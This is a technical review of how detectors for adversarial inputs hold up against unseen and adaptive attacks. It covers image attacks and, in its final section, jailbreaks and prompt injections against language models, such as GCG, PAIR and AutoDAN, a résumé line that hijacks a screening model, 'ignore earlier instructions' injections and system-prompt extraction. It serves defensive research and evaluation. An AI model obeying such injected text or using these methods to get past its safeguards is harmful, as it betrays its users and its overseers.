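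Some of the unseen attacks are also easy to detect without any training on adversarial examples. On Tiny-ImageNet with one of the three models, the probability of the model's top answer separated all four unseen attacks from ordinary images better than the PGD-trained detector did. On STL-10, another set of small photographs, the trained detector did much better than the top probability. With the same model, it scored 0.934 against CW2, while the top probability scored 0.626.

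On PGD, adding the two transformation-based features to the basic description of matches raised the detection rate at a 5% false positive rate from 74.1% to 88.25%, the largest gain from any single group of features. Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran this comparison only on PGD, the attack the detector had trained on, so it is unknown whether the transformations also help against unseen attacks or account for some of the losses.

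The remaining detectors don't transform the input. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates 51 statistics directly from the image, most of them describing fine detail and edges, and trains a small classifier on them. It reports results for 16 pairings of training and test data, using FGSM, PGD, CW and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures. In four pairings, the test set mixes all four attacks, including the one used for training, so only the other 12 test purely on unseen attacks.

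One of those 12 shows that the alarm threshold can overfit even when the scores don't. A neural network trained on CW examples was 99.0% accurate on FGSM and 99.3% on PGD, but only 86.17% on DAmageNet. Its ROC-AUC on DAmageNet was still 0.992, so it gave nearly all the adversarial images higher scores than the ordinary ones, but the cutoff it had learned from CW was poorly placed for DAmageNet. In a balanced test with no false alarms, 86.17% accuracy would mean that it missed about 28% of the attacks, most of which a lower cutoff would have caught. This supports setting the threshold on legitimate images alone, as feature squeezing does.

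Yang and colleagues also tested images designed to make a vision-language model answer requests that it should refuse. Detection accuracy was 86.82% when each pixel could change by up to 16/255 and 98.20% when the changes had no limit. They divided these images into training and test sets, so the detector may have seen this attack in training. Feature squeezing shows the opposite pattern, with stronger attacks harder to detect. Image statistics respond to the perturbation, which grows with the attack's strength. Feature squeezing's disagreement score depends on how easily the model's wrong answer changes, and a strong attack makes that answer harder to change.

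Testing on attacks related to FGSM can also make newer detectors seem to transfer better than they do. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained a detector on one of eight attacks at a time and tested it on the rest. Training on FGSM gave an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for adversarial and ordinary images) of 99.25% on other gradient-based attacks such as BIM and PGD, but the score was 84.39% on TIPIM, whose perturbations the paper describes as physical in character. Training on BIM instead raised the TIPIM score to 89.02%, and training on either of two other FGSM variants raised it to about 94%. The choice among these closely related training attacks therefore changed the score on TIPIM by about 10 points.

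A detector can also do well on many attacks because it has trained on all of them. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) represents the activity inside a network as a graph, whose connections show how signals pass from layer to layer, and uses a second network to classify the graph. When Ben Hmida and Khan trained this detector on six attacks on CIFAR-10, its accuracy on each of the six was at least 99.75%. They distinguish this result from detecting an unseen attack and decline to call it "attack-agnostic", since the training data included every attack in the test.

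For a stricter test, Ben Hmida and Khan trained the detector only on white-box attacks, which use the model's gradients, and tested it on black-box attacks, which don't have access to them. Accuracy was 98.33% on each of the three black-box attacks. When they trained it only on black-box attacks and tested it on white-box ones, accuracy was 100% on FGSM and on a PGD variant from AutoAttack, and 96.67% on ordinary PGD. They consider these results their strongest evidence that the detector transfers.

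Those percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. The published figures are consistent with a test of only 30 adversarial and 30 ordinary images per attack, in which an accuracy of 98.33% means one mistake in 60. A detector that catches all 30 adversarial images could still have a true detection rate as low as about 90%. All six attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, about ten times the limit that Gupta and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The unseen attacks found their perturbations differently from the known ones, but used the same distance measure and the same unusually large limit.

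## What happens when the attacker knows the combination?

A detection rate on known attacks is the share of existing adversarial examples that a detector catches. An adaptive attacker, who knows the detector, can create new ones. For each image, the attacker needs to find only one altered version that fools the model without being detected.

### Average case and worst case

Let c_k(x′) equal 1 if combination k raises an alarm on the altered image x′, and 0 if it doesn't. If the known attacks supply n successful examples, the detection rate is

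D_k = (1/n) Σᵢ c_k(x′ᵢ).

For the worst case, take N original images and a limit on the attacker, such as a change of at most 0.3 to any pixel. Let A_j be the set of all altered versions of image j that stay within the limit and fool the model. The worst-case rate is

W_k = (1/N) Σⱼ min c_k(x′),

where the minimum runs over every x′ in A_j. An image counts as protected only if the combination catches every version in its set, or if the set is empty.

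The two rates can rank combinations in opposite orders. In this invented example, each of four images has three altered versions that stay within the limit and fool the model. The known attacks produce two of the three for each image.

| Image | A: known versions caught | A: third version caught | B: known versions caught | B: third version caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 2 | No | 2 of 2 | Yes |
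| 2 | 2 of 2 | No | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 of 2 | No | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 of 2 | Yes | 0 of 2 | Yes |

Combination A detects all eight known adversarial examples (100%) and B detects six (75%), so a designer choosing by detection rate would pick A. But an adaptive attacker gets past A on three of the four images and past B on only one, so the worst-case detection rates are 25% for A and 75% for B.

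A designer can calculate D_k by running the detector on a test set. W_k is much harder to find, because nobody can check every altered version of a real image. An attack gives only an upper limit on W_k. If it gets past the detector on 68% of images, W_k is at most 32%, which can refute a claim of robustness. An attack that gets past on only 1% doesn't establish robustness, because the upper limit is then 99% and a better attack may lower it.

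### An attack designed for feature squeezing

He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They first tested feature squeezing, starting with an optimiser like CW2's and building the defence into its search.

For median smoothing, the attackers added the filter to the model so that the optimiser could account for it. Rounding is harder to handle because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, which gives the optimiser no direction to follow. So they checked the rounded image after each step, restarted the search from several random points, and kept the smallest change that worked. Against the joint detector, the optimiser followed the gradients for the original and smoothed images. The attackers kept only results whose joint score, which also included the rounded copy, was below 0.3076,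 the threshold in an early version of feature squeezing.

He et al. drew 100 random test images from each dataset and attacked those the model classified correctly. They succeeded on all of them against every defence in the table below, which gives the average L2 distance between the original and altered images.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median smoothing, 2×2 | 1.57 | 0.205 |
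| Rounding (1-bit on MNIST, 3-bit on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Joint detector with both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, evading the joint detector took a change 23% larger, in L2 distance, than evading rounding alone. On CIFAR-10, it took a smaller change than evading rounding alone. The CIFAR-10 images that evaded the joint detector had an average disagreement score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 average for unaltered images. Lowering the detection threshold would therefore probably have flagged many ordinary images before it caught most of the adversarial ones.

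The CIFAR-10 result is odd, because an image that evades the joint detector should also fool the model after rounding, unless the model is nearly undecided between two classes. Most likely, the search against rounding alone missed smaller changes that would have worked. The single-transformation figures also give the change needed to keep the model wrong after the transformation, which is slightly different from the change needed to evade a detector built on it. The 23% is therefore only a rough estimate of how much harder combining transformations makes the attack.

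He and colleagues also combined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately, none of which transforms the input. An image was flagged if any of the three detected it as adversarial. The change an attacker needed to make on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which they judged still imperceptible. The increase was small partly because the detectors shared weaknesses. Examples built to evade one of the two stronger detectors also evaded the other 43% or 51% of the time, depending on which one they were built to evade, and evaded the weakest detector more than 90% of the time.

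### The reply from the designers of feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues obtained the attack code and ran it on the combination they had chosen for MNIST, 1-bit rounding with 2×2 median smoothing. They used a different model from He and colleagues, and their threshold of 0.0029 was about a hundredth as large. They attacked the same 100 images as in their static tests, aiming for any wrong class, the next class in the list, or the class with the lowest predicted probability.

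They then replaced the usual rounding cutoff of 0.5 between black and white with a random one, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625. Finally, they let the attacker prepare for this by searching for images that worked at cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Test | Any wrong class | Next class | Least likely class |
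|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff, unlimited change | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Fixed cutoff, change capped at 0.3 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random cutoff, unlimited change | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Random cutoff, prepared attacker, unlimited change | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

Xu and colleagues rightly argue that the unlimited figures do not usefully measure robustness, because an attacker who may change anything can always force a wrong answer, often by making the image unrecognisable. Such an attacker could replace a picture of a 3 with an ordinary picture of an 8. The model would classify it as an 8, and no detector should flag it. The true worst-case rate without a limit is therefore 0% for any usable detector.

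By the same argument, the 24% is not reassuring, because a low success rate with no limit can only mean that the attack is weak. Sharma and Chen's static tests confirm this, since CW2 with a higher confidence setting got past the same MNIST combination on at least 87% of images. An attack that takes the detector into account should do at least as well as one that ignores it, so Xu and colleagues' adaptive attack was far from the worst case.

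Their strongest evidence is the result with changes capped at 0.3, a limit that many papers use for MNIST. There is reason to expect other attacks to struggle at this limit too, because nearly all MNIST pixels are too close to black or white for a change of 0.3 to push them across the rounding cutoff. That leaves the attacker only the few grey pixels at the edges of the digit, so whatever the attacker does, the rounded copy hardly changes. If the model gets the altered image wrong and the rounded copy right, the disagreement score will far exceed 0.0029.

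This protection is narrower than the figures of 1% and 0% suggest. Xu and colleagues clipped the changes from a search that minimises L2 distance, and a search designed to stay within the cap might do better. The cap also rules out L0 attacks such as CW0 and JSMA, although both were among the known attacks used to choose the combination. The argument about grey pixels fails for colour photographs, because 5-bit rounding puts every pixel value within about 4 steps (out of 255) of a rounding boundary, so a small change can push it across. Xu and colleagues tested only the MNIST combination with this attack, because they had no suitable version of non-local means for the other two combinations.

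The attack took about 20 seconds per digit, around 60 times as long as CW2, but that won't deter an attacker who needs only one image.

### Does random choice keep the attacker guessing?

Randomising the cutoff helped at first, but much of the benefit disappeared once the attacker prepared for it. For attacks aiming at any wrong class, the success rate fell by 51 points and then recovered by about 30. When the target was the least likely class, the prepared attacker did slightly better against the random cutoff than the original attack had against the fixed one, although the 4.5-point difference on 100 images could be chance. The changes to the images also grew, with the average L2 distance for any wrong class rising from 2.80 to 3.63.

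Three cutoffs were enough because they span most of the random range. A randomly drawn cutoff falls between 0.4 and 0.6 about 89% of the time. If an altered image has no pixel values in that interval, every cutoff within it produces the same black-and-white copy.

A designer might hope that choosing at random from many more combinations would be safer. Boughdiri and colleagues list random ensembles among recent ways to strengthen transformation-based detectors against adaptive attacks. Gupta and colleagues make this claim most explicitly for the sequences found by their genetic search. They collected 40 sequences from tests on 20 attack types and estimated that these could form more than 50,000 sets able to cover all the attacks. They argue that if the detector picks one set at random for each input, an attacker has only a 1 in 50,000 chance of guessing it.

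The attacker's chance of success would be 1 in 50,000 only if each adversarial example evaded exactly one of the 50,000 sets. An example that evades 15,000 of them has a 30% chance, whether or not the attacker guesses which set is in use. The sets are built from the same few smoothing, sharpening and noise operations, so an example that evades one set will probably evade others.

The attacker can also find such an example without examining all 50,000 sets. The standard attack on random defences is expectation over transformation, which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* introduced. It samples random choices, averages their gradients, and moves the image in the average direction. The accuracy of the average depends on the number of samples, not on the number of possible choices. An estimate of q from 100 random draws has a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points, whether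 the defender has 50,000 sets or 50 billion.

Gupta and colleagues ran an adaptive attack, but on one fixed sequence (blur, adaptive smoothing, pixelation). It lowered the F1 only from 0.93 to 0.91 on MNIST and from 0.91 to 0.89 on CIFAR-10, and they state that their defence can reach 80% accuracy against it. The attack, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), substitutes an approximate gradient for an operation that has no useful one. As they describe it, they treated the sequence as part of the defended model, so the attack would look for images that still fool the model after processing. But their detector relies on the difference image, not the model's answer. To evade it, an attacker would have to make the difference image look like one from a clean image, so the small drop in F1 is weak evidence that the detector resists adaptive attacks.

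Random choice has one advantage for a detector. An attacker whose example evades 30% of the random choices will, on average, set off more than two alarms before getting through. Xu and colleagues note that the operator of an online system could use such alarms to identify and exclude malicious clients. Random choice helps less if the system must stop the first successful attack or can't connect repeated attempts to one client.

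### A barrage of random transformations

The best-studied test of large random combinations comes from image classification, where the goal is to classify adversarial examples correctly rather than detect them. Raff et al. (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, combined many individually weak transformations, choosing several at random for each input and applying them in random order with random settings. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the transformations come from ten groups, including JPEG compression, added noise, zooming and colour changes.

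The number of possible sequences grows quickly. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives it as n!/(n − k)! for k transformations chosen from n. Choosing five from ten gives 30,240 ordered sequences, not counting variations in the transformations' settings.

Raff et al. tested the defence against PGD attacks that averaged over the random choices and used BPDA for operations without gradients. They reported accuracy up to 24 times that of previous work, which Sitawarin (2022), in *Demystify Random Transform Defenses*, gives as a rise from 1.5% to 36% under attack. In a supplement, Raff (2019) checked 1,000 ImageNet images for gradients large or small enough to make the attack fail and found no sign of them, though a gradient of normal size can still point in the wrong direction.

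Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that this had probably happened. Raff et al.'s version of BPDA trains a small neural network to imitate each transformation and uses that network's gradient. Some imitations were poor. For example, the network can move information by fewer than 11 pixels, so it can't reproduce a crop that shifts parts of a 224-pixel-wide image much further. When several transformations are applied in a row, one bad imitation can spoil the whole gradient.

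They rebuilt the defence and attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with different ways of estimating the gradient. The table shows the percentage of images that the model still classified correctly.

| How the attack estimated the gradient | 26 transformations | 21 differentiable transformations |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| BPDA | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Treating every transformation as if it did nothing | 36.5 | 41.3 |
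| Exact gradients wherever they exist | 25.2 | 26.1 |

The BPDA attack was less effective than one that ignored the transformations. The defence had looked about twice as robust as it was because the attack used poor gradient estimates, not because the attacker couldn't predict the random choices.

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to make random transformations as effective a defence as possible. They tuned the probability and strength of each of 33 transformations, up to 66 numbers in all. They used Bayesian optimisation, which estimates statistically how the settings affect the result and uses that estimate to choose which settings to try next. For each trial, they trained a classifier with the proposed settings and measured its accuracy under attack. This is closer to W_k than a detection rate on stored examples is, because the attack is adapted to each candidate. It also took a lot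 of computation, so they shortened the training and used fewer images and fewer attack steps.

A full-strength attack on the tuned defence, which combined a different loss function with an optimiser better suited to noisy gradients, cut accuracy on Imagenette from 89.0% to 6.3%. The usual attack, which averages over random choices, had left accuracy at 70.8%. AutoAttack left it at 85.5% even with averaging added, so a designer who relied on AutoAttack would have thought the defence almost unbreakable. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 33.8% under the usual attack and 29.9% under the new one, a much smaller gap.

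The tuning may have overfit to the shortened attack by favouring settings that resisted only that attack, as can happen with known static attacks. It's also possible that no settings of these transformations are robust on Imagenette, and the final accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), which appeared four months later, still describes the defence from Raff et al. as one of the few that hold up against attacks tailored to them. Sitawarin and colleagues had shown that the attack behind the original 36% was weak, which makes that claim doubtful. Their own 25.2% isn't a direct correction of the 36%, because they had to rebuild the defence without the official code and used a smaller dataset.

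Attacking a detector differs from attacking a classifier because the attacker must keep the disagreement score low as well as cause a wrong answer. These goals often coincide, since an altered image that gets the same confident wrong answer after most of the random transformations also produces little disagreement. The results for classifiers therefore raise serious doubts about random detectors, though they don't measure how those detectors would perform.

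### Detector-aware tests in 2026

Some recent papers attack each detector through its own score. In *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), a second network, the verifier, rejects the image if it gives the classifier's answer too low a probability. The verifier is trained on PGD examples made to fool the classifier and challenge the verifier at the same time. The table shows how often successful targeted attacks got past each detector, with thresholds set for a false positive rate of about 5%.

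| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (street numbers) | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, L∞ attack (PGD) | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, L2 attack | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |
| Best of four older kinds of detector, L∞ attack | 98.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |

The four older kinds of detector, which use the classifier's confidence or internal activity, failed almost completely. The verifier did much better, but more than half of the L∞ attacks still bypassed it. Two other L∞ attacks that it hadn't seen in training had success rates within about one point of PGD's. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, the bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8% when the verifier wasn't trained on attacks aimed at it.

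The L2 results suggest that a detector can become dependent on the adaptive attacks used to build it, just as it can on static ones. On CIFAR-10, the verifier flagged only 2.7% of the L2 examples at a threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary images. The size of the permitted change may explain part of this. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255, the L∞ limit, gives an L2 distance of 1.74, while the L2 attack could go up to 3.0. On full 96-by-96 STL-10 images, the same L∞ limit would permit an L2 distance of 5.2. If the tests used that size, the L2 attack had the tighter limit there, which would fit its much lower success rate.

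*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) transfers a detector trained on one classifier to another and tests it against four detector-aware attacks. Each attack gives equal weight to increasing the classifier's error and getting the detector to label the input "clean". Under these attacks, the paper reports a ROC-AUC of 0.877 for the transferred detector, compared with 0.840 for detectors trained from scratch on the new classifier. At a fixed threshold, the transferred detector's accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 66.5% for those trained from scratch.

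Vashagh and Razavi-Far argue that weak attacks don't explain the results, because these attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to 9%. That confirms that the attacks fooled the classifier, but not that they evaded the detector nearly as well as possible. The detector's ROC-AUC was 0.836 on FGSM. If the four attacks count equally in the average, it must have averaged about 0.89 on the three iterative ones, so it detected them better than the cruder FGSM. This could be because failed FGSM examples resemble clean images, or because the attacks balanced their two goals poorly. Trying several weightings of those goals would help to tell these explanations apart.

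Neither of these detectors transforms its input. Their evaluations show how to test a detector against an informed attacker, but they give no figures for combinations of transformations.

### Do rankings on static attacks predict rankings under adaptive ones?

A proper answer would require a list of combinations tested on the same model, first on stored examples and then with a strong attack designed for each one. The closest substitute is to set the static detection rates that Xu and colleagues published for single transformations beside the changes that He and colleagues needed to defeat them. For MNIST, the figures are:

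| Transformation | Static detection rate | Average L2 change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1-bit depth | 90.3% | 3.86 |
| Median, 2×2 | 86.8% | 1.57 |
| Median, 3×3 | 78.1% | 1.29 |
| 2-bit depth | 65.6% | 1.69 |

The same transformation is best by both measures, but 2-bit rounding ranks last at detecting static examples and second at increasing the change the attacker needs. Median smoothing with a 2×2 window caught 86.8% of static examples but raised the change needed only from 1.38 to 1.57.

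On CIFAR-10, median smoothing with a 2×2 window detected 83.6% of static examples, while 3-bit rounding detected 40.9%. But the adaptive attack needed a much larger average change against rounding (0.945) than against median smoothing (0.205, slightly less than with no defence). A designer choosing by static detection rate would have picked median smoothing, which gave no measurable protection against this attack.

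The comparison is imperfect because the two groups used different models, and one measured detection while the other measured wrong answers after the transformation. Rounding's high figure may also be due to the lack of a useful gradient, especially since the joint detector, which includes the same 3-bit rounding, could be evaded with a smaller change.

Sitawarin and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, although both of their attacks were adaptive. The set of 21 differentiable transformations beat the larger set by 13 percentage points under BPDA, but by less than one point when the attack used exact gradients wherever they exist.

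## Does the same problem arise in detecting attacks on language models?

Language models face two common kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. A prompt injection is text that diverts a model from its user's task. For example, a job applicant might add a line to a résumé that makes a screening program answer "Hire him" regardless of the rest.

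Some detectors of attacks on language models work much like feature squeezing, but they compare the model's responses to altered copies of a prompt. Their designers also choose the alterations that work best on known attacks, so the same two risks arise. Chance variation in the sample matters less in the main example below because it uses thousands of prompts, but the choice still depends on which attacks the designers had collected.

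### Why altering a prompt can break an attack

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) tested three jailbreak methods. GCG searches for a string of apparently meaningless text to add to a harmful request. PAIR has one language model write and revise readable prompts, often with a fictional setting, until the target model complies. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to refine human-written jailbreaks.

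A GCG string is fragile because the search fitted it to the model piece by piece, so changing a few characters often makes the model refuse again. A readable jailbreak relies more on its meaning, which typos don't destroy. Ji and colleagues tested each method on 50 harmful requests, and every attempt succeeded against undefended Vicuna, an open-source model. They then added a defence that randomly swaps characters in ten copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the responses. GCG's success rate fell to 0%, but PAIR's was still 46% and AutoDAN's 56%.

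Rewriting a prompt can preserve the idea behind an attack. When Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts, it turned 83 of the meaningless strings into readable instructions, such as a request for a cheerful tone. Yet a defence based on paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate to 12%, which suggests that the attack usually depends on its exact wording as well.

### How JailGuard measures disagreement

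Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JAILGUARD*, built a detector for both jailbreaks and prompt injections, in text and in images. They posted the first version of *JailGuard* in December 2023 and revised it until March 2025. The detector works in five steps:

1. It makes eight altered copies of the input, called variants.
2. It sends each variant to the model and collects the responses.
3. It turns each response into a list of numbers that represents the average meaning of its words, and calculates the similarity S_ij between every two responses.
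4. It divides each response's similarities by their total, Q_i(k) = S_ik / (S_i1 + … + S_i8), so that they add up to 1 like probabilities.
5. It calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence between every two of these lists, D_ij = Σ_k Q_i(k) ln(Q_i(k)/Q_j(k)), and raises an alarm if any value reaches a threshold.

The threshold is 0.02 for text on GPT-3.5 and 0.025 for images on MiniGPT-4, a model that accepts pictures as well as text.

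Feature squeezing compares each altered copy with the original, but JailGuard compares the variants only with each other. If every alteration stops a jailbreak from working, the model refuses all eight variants, and the comparison misses the attack because the responses agree. JailGuard therefore also raises an alarm whenever all the responses contain a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry".

One unusual response can be enough to trigger an alarm. If seven responses are identical, the largest divergence reaches 0.02 once the eighth response's similarity to the others falls to about 0.75. This helps when only one variant breaks the attack, but it has the same drawback as feature squeezing's maximum rule. In a test on 1,000 text prompts, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of variants from 2 to 32, and the detection rate rose from 66.25% to 100%. For most transformations, though, accuracy peaked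 at between 6 and 14 variants and then fell, because harmless prompts also had more chances to produce an odd response. Open-ended requests cause many false alarms because the model may give completely different answers each time, such as when someone asks for names for a chat group.

### How Zhang and colleagues chose the combination

JailGuard has 18 transformations, which Zhang and colleagues call mutators. Ten alter images and eight alter text. Sixteen make random changes. The other two, described as guided by meaning, use word frequency to find the three most important sentences in a prompt. They then change characters in those sentences five times as often as elsewhere.

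To test them, Zhang and colleagues collected 4,000 successful text attacks of 12 types and 6,000 ordinary prompts, along with 400 image attacks of three types and 600 ordinary image inputs. They randomly selected 70% of this data as a development set. They picked three transformations for text and three for images based on how each performed on the development set, and assigned each an optimised probability of producing a variant. They also used the development set, including its attacks, to set the thresholds.

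They then measured their main published rates on the whole dataset, including the 70% of examples they had used to choose the detector. They did not hold out any attack type.

For text, the combination uses punctuation insertion, targeted insertion, and translation into another language and back. The table compares this combination with single transformations. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

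| Text transformation | Accuracy | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 80.95% | 78.23% | 17.2% |
| Random insertion | 81.31% | 70.18% | 11.3% |
| Random deletion | 82.40% | 75.35% | 12.9% |
| Punctuation insertion | 81.40% | 65.70% | 8.1% |
| Synonym replacement | 75.21% | 79.30% | 27.5% |
| Translation | 80.93% | 83.43% | 20.7% |
| Targeted replacement | 82.02% | 84.23% | 19.5% |
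| Targeted insertion | 84.73% | 79.15% | 11.6% |
| Combination | 86.14% | 86.10% | 13.8% |

As with feature squeezing, the best combination isn't made up of the transformations that work best on their own. Punctuation insertion has the lowest detection rate in the table, but it also disturbs the fewest ordinary prompts.

The combination catches 278 more attacks than targeted insertion but raises 137 more false alarms, so it is more accurate only when attacks are common enough. Attacks make up 40% of the prompts in this dataset. If they made up less than about a quarter, targeted insertion would be more accurate, and the share is probably far lower than that in most real systems.

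Much of the combination's lead also depends on its tuned probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues used the same three transformations with random probabilities, accuracy fell to 82.97%, lower than with targeted insertion alone. Picking at random from all the text transformations gave 82.31%, only slightly less.

They estimate that accuracy would reach 95.89% if the detector could always use whichever of its three transformations gave the right result. But a defender couldn't tell which result was right without already knowing whether the prompt was an attack.

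### Luck and the known attacks in JailGuard

Chance variation in the sample of prompts probably had little effect on the text results. There are 56 ways to choose three transformations from eight. With about 7,000 development prompts, Hoeffding's inequality puts all 56 measured accuracies within 2.3 percentage points of their true values, with 95% probability. Allowing 1,000 different sets of probabilities for each trio widens the margin only to 3.2 points. These are worst-case margins for independent prompts, but many jailbreaks share a template, and accounting for that would widen the margins.

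The image results are less certain. The image combination uses rotation, blur and posterization, which reduces the number of colour levels much as bit-depth reduction does. Its accuracy was 82.90%, compared with 81.10% for conversion to greyscale, the best single transformation, so it classified 18 more of the 1,000 inputs correctly. The published rates imply that the two detectors disagree on at least 74 inputs, so a sign test gives a p-value of at least about 0.05, before correcting for having picked the combination from many.

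Different transformations worked best against different attacks. Synonym replacement caught 96.84% of the jailbreaks from TAP, in which a language model refines its prompts step by step. Translation caught 90.31% of the jailbreaks based on human-written templates. Punctuation insertion did worst on long templates, because a few stray marks don't change a template's story. A designer who had collected mostly GCG strings, or mostly long role-playing prompts, might therefore have chosen other transformations.

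The combination caught more than 70% of the examples for 10 of the 12 types of text attack. One of the remaining two may be DeepInception, which contributed only two prompts to the dataset because nearly all of its 300 attempts failed.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that JailGuard may fail on unseen attacks and advise users to retune it for their own model. Later comparisons don't always retune it. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) describes a version of JailGuard for other models, with default thresholds still set to 0.02 and 0.025. A comparison that uses these defaults without retuning may underrate JailGuard for reasons unrelated to its transformations.

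Zhang and colleagues' own comparisons may have the opposite bias. They tuned JailGuard on their dataset, but used a different set of harmful prompts to set the threshold of a competing detector, which looks for statistically unusual text. That detector flagged about 94% of the ordinary prompts, which reflects its threshold more than its method.

### Learning which alteration to use

Ji and colleagues trained a small network to choose alterations for each prompt. Their defence makes ten copies of a prompt, and the network draws one of seven alterations for each copy: correcting the spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing, or reformatting. The model answers all ten copies, and the defence refuses the request if most of the answers are refusals. This majority vote works much like an attack detector, although it is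 not quite one.

During training, the network received a reward when the model refused an attack or correctly answered an ordinary prompt, and a penalty otherwise. The training data had 50 prompts each from GCG, PAIR and a set of ordinary instructions, and none of these prompts appeared in the tests. AutoDAN was not used in training, so it serves as an unseen attack.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. The last column shows how often a judge preferred Vicuna's answers over a reference model's on ordinary prompts.

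| Defence | Vicuna: GCG | Vicuna: PAIR | Vicuna: AutoDAN | Llama-2: GCG | Llama-2: PAIR | Llama-2: AutoDAN | GPT-3.5: PAIR | GPT-3.5: AutoDAN | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 86 | 76 | 92 | 58 | 86.9 |
| Spelling correction | 14 | 52 | 50 | 0 | 60 | 28 | 62 | 10 | 81.9 |
| Summary | 4 | 28 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 34 | 0 | 63.1 |
| Random choice | 8 | 44 | 44 | 4 | 46 | 10 | 38 | 6 | 68.2 |
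| Learned choice | 2 | 20 | 26 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 84.4 |

The network's learned choice and always summarising, which needs no training, both work about as well on AutoDAN as on PAIR, or better. The network stopped four, two and three more PAIR attacks out of 50 than summarising did on the three models. On AutoDAN, which the network had not seen in training, it stopped one more attack on Vicuna and no more on the other two models, where summarising had already stopped them all. These results give little evidence that what the network learned about attacks carries over to new ones.

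The learned choice of transformations has a clearer benefit on ordinary prompts. The network favours summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling correction and changes of tense for ordinary prompts. It can only do this by recognising which prompts look like attacks, so a new attack that resembled an ordinary request might be altered only slightly and still succeed. Attackers can also adapt to such defences. On Vicuna, AutoDAN's success rate against the learned choice rose from 26% to 42% when it attacked the defended model directly.

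The same table shows how a designer could overfit by choosing a single alteration. A designer who is protecting Llama-2 and knows only GCG would find that spelling correction, paraphrasing and summarising all reduce GCG's success rate to 0%. The designer might sensibly break the tie by picking spelling correction, which does the least damage to ordinary prompts. But PAIR would then succeed 60% of the time, compared with 28% after summarising. The designer couldn't have found this difference by testing on the 50 GCG prompts, and more of them probably wouldn't have helped much.

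### Tests on attacks left out of training

Several recent studies test prompt detectors on attacks they weren't trained on. The studies test trained classifiers, not combinations of alterations, so they give only indirect evidence about detectors like JailGuard. The detectors' results range from almost perfect to poor.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for attacks that extract a model's hidden instructions. The detector was trained on three families of attack at a time and tested on the fourth. It caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. However, all four families share one goal, so the detector could have learned to recognise that goal.

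*BASIS* (2026) reports similar success with classifiers that read a model's internal attention patterns. Each classifier was trained on one type of prompt injection and tested on five others. Most log-losses on the unseen types were between 0.15 and 0.27, where 0 is perfect and a classifier that always gives a probability of 50% scores 0.69. But five of the six types are simple techniques that also appear in JailGuard's dataset, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions or pretending that its task is complete, and one type combines several of the others. Transfer between them is therefore a bit like transfer from FGSM to BIM and PGD.

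Detectors do worse when new attacks differ more from the ones they trained on. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) tests a detector trained on direct injections, which attackers type into the prompt. Against indirect injections, which attackers hide in documents the model reads, it worked only when the injected text told the model to ignore its instructions. Detectors trained on indirect injections also worked well on other types, but raised false alarms on documents from an unfamiliar source.

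Even new wording can reduce detection. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) studies injections that take effect only when a certain condition occurs. It kept 30% of the phrases used to build these attacks out of training. When attacks built from those phrases were hidden in ordinary emails, the detector caught 88.0% of them, with a false positive rate of 4.7%. Its ROC-AUC was 0.977, compared with 0.9999 when the attacks appeared on their own, so testing them only on their own would have missed most of the problem.

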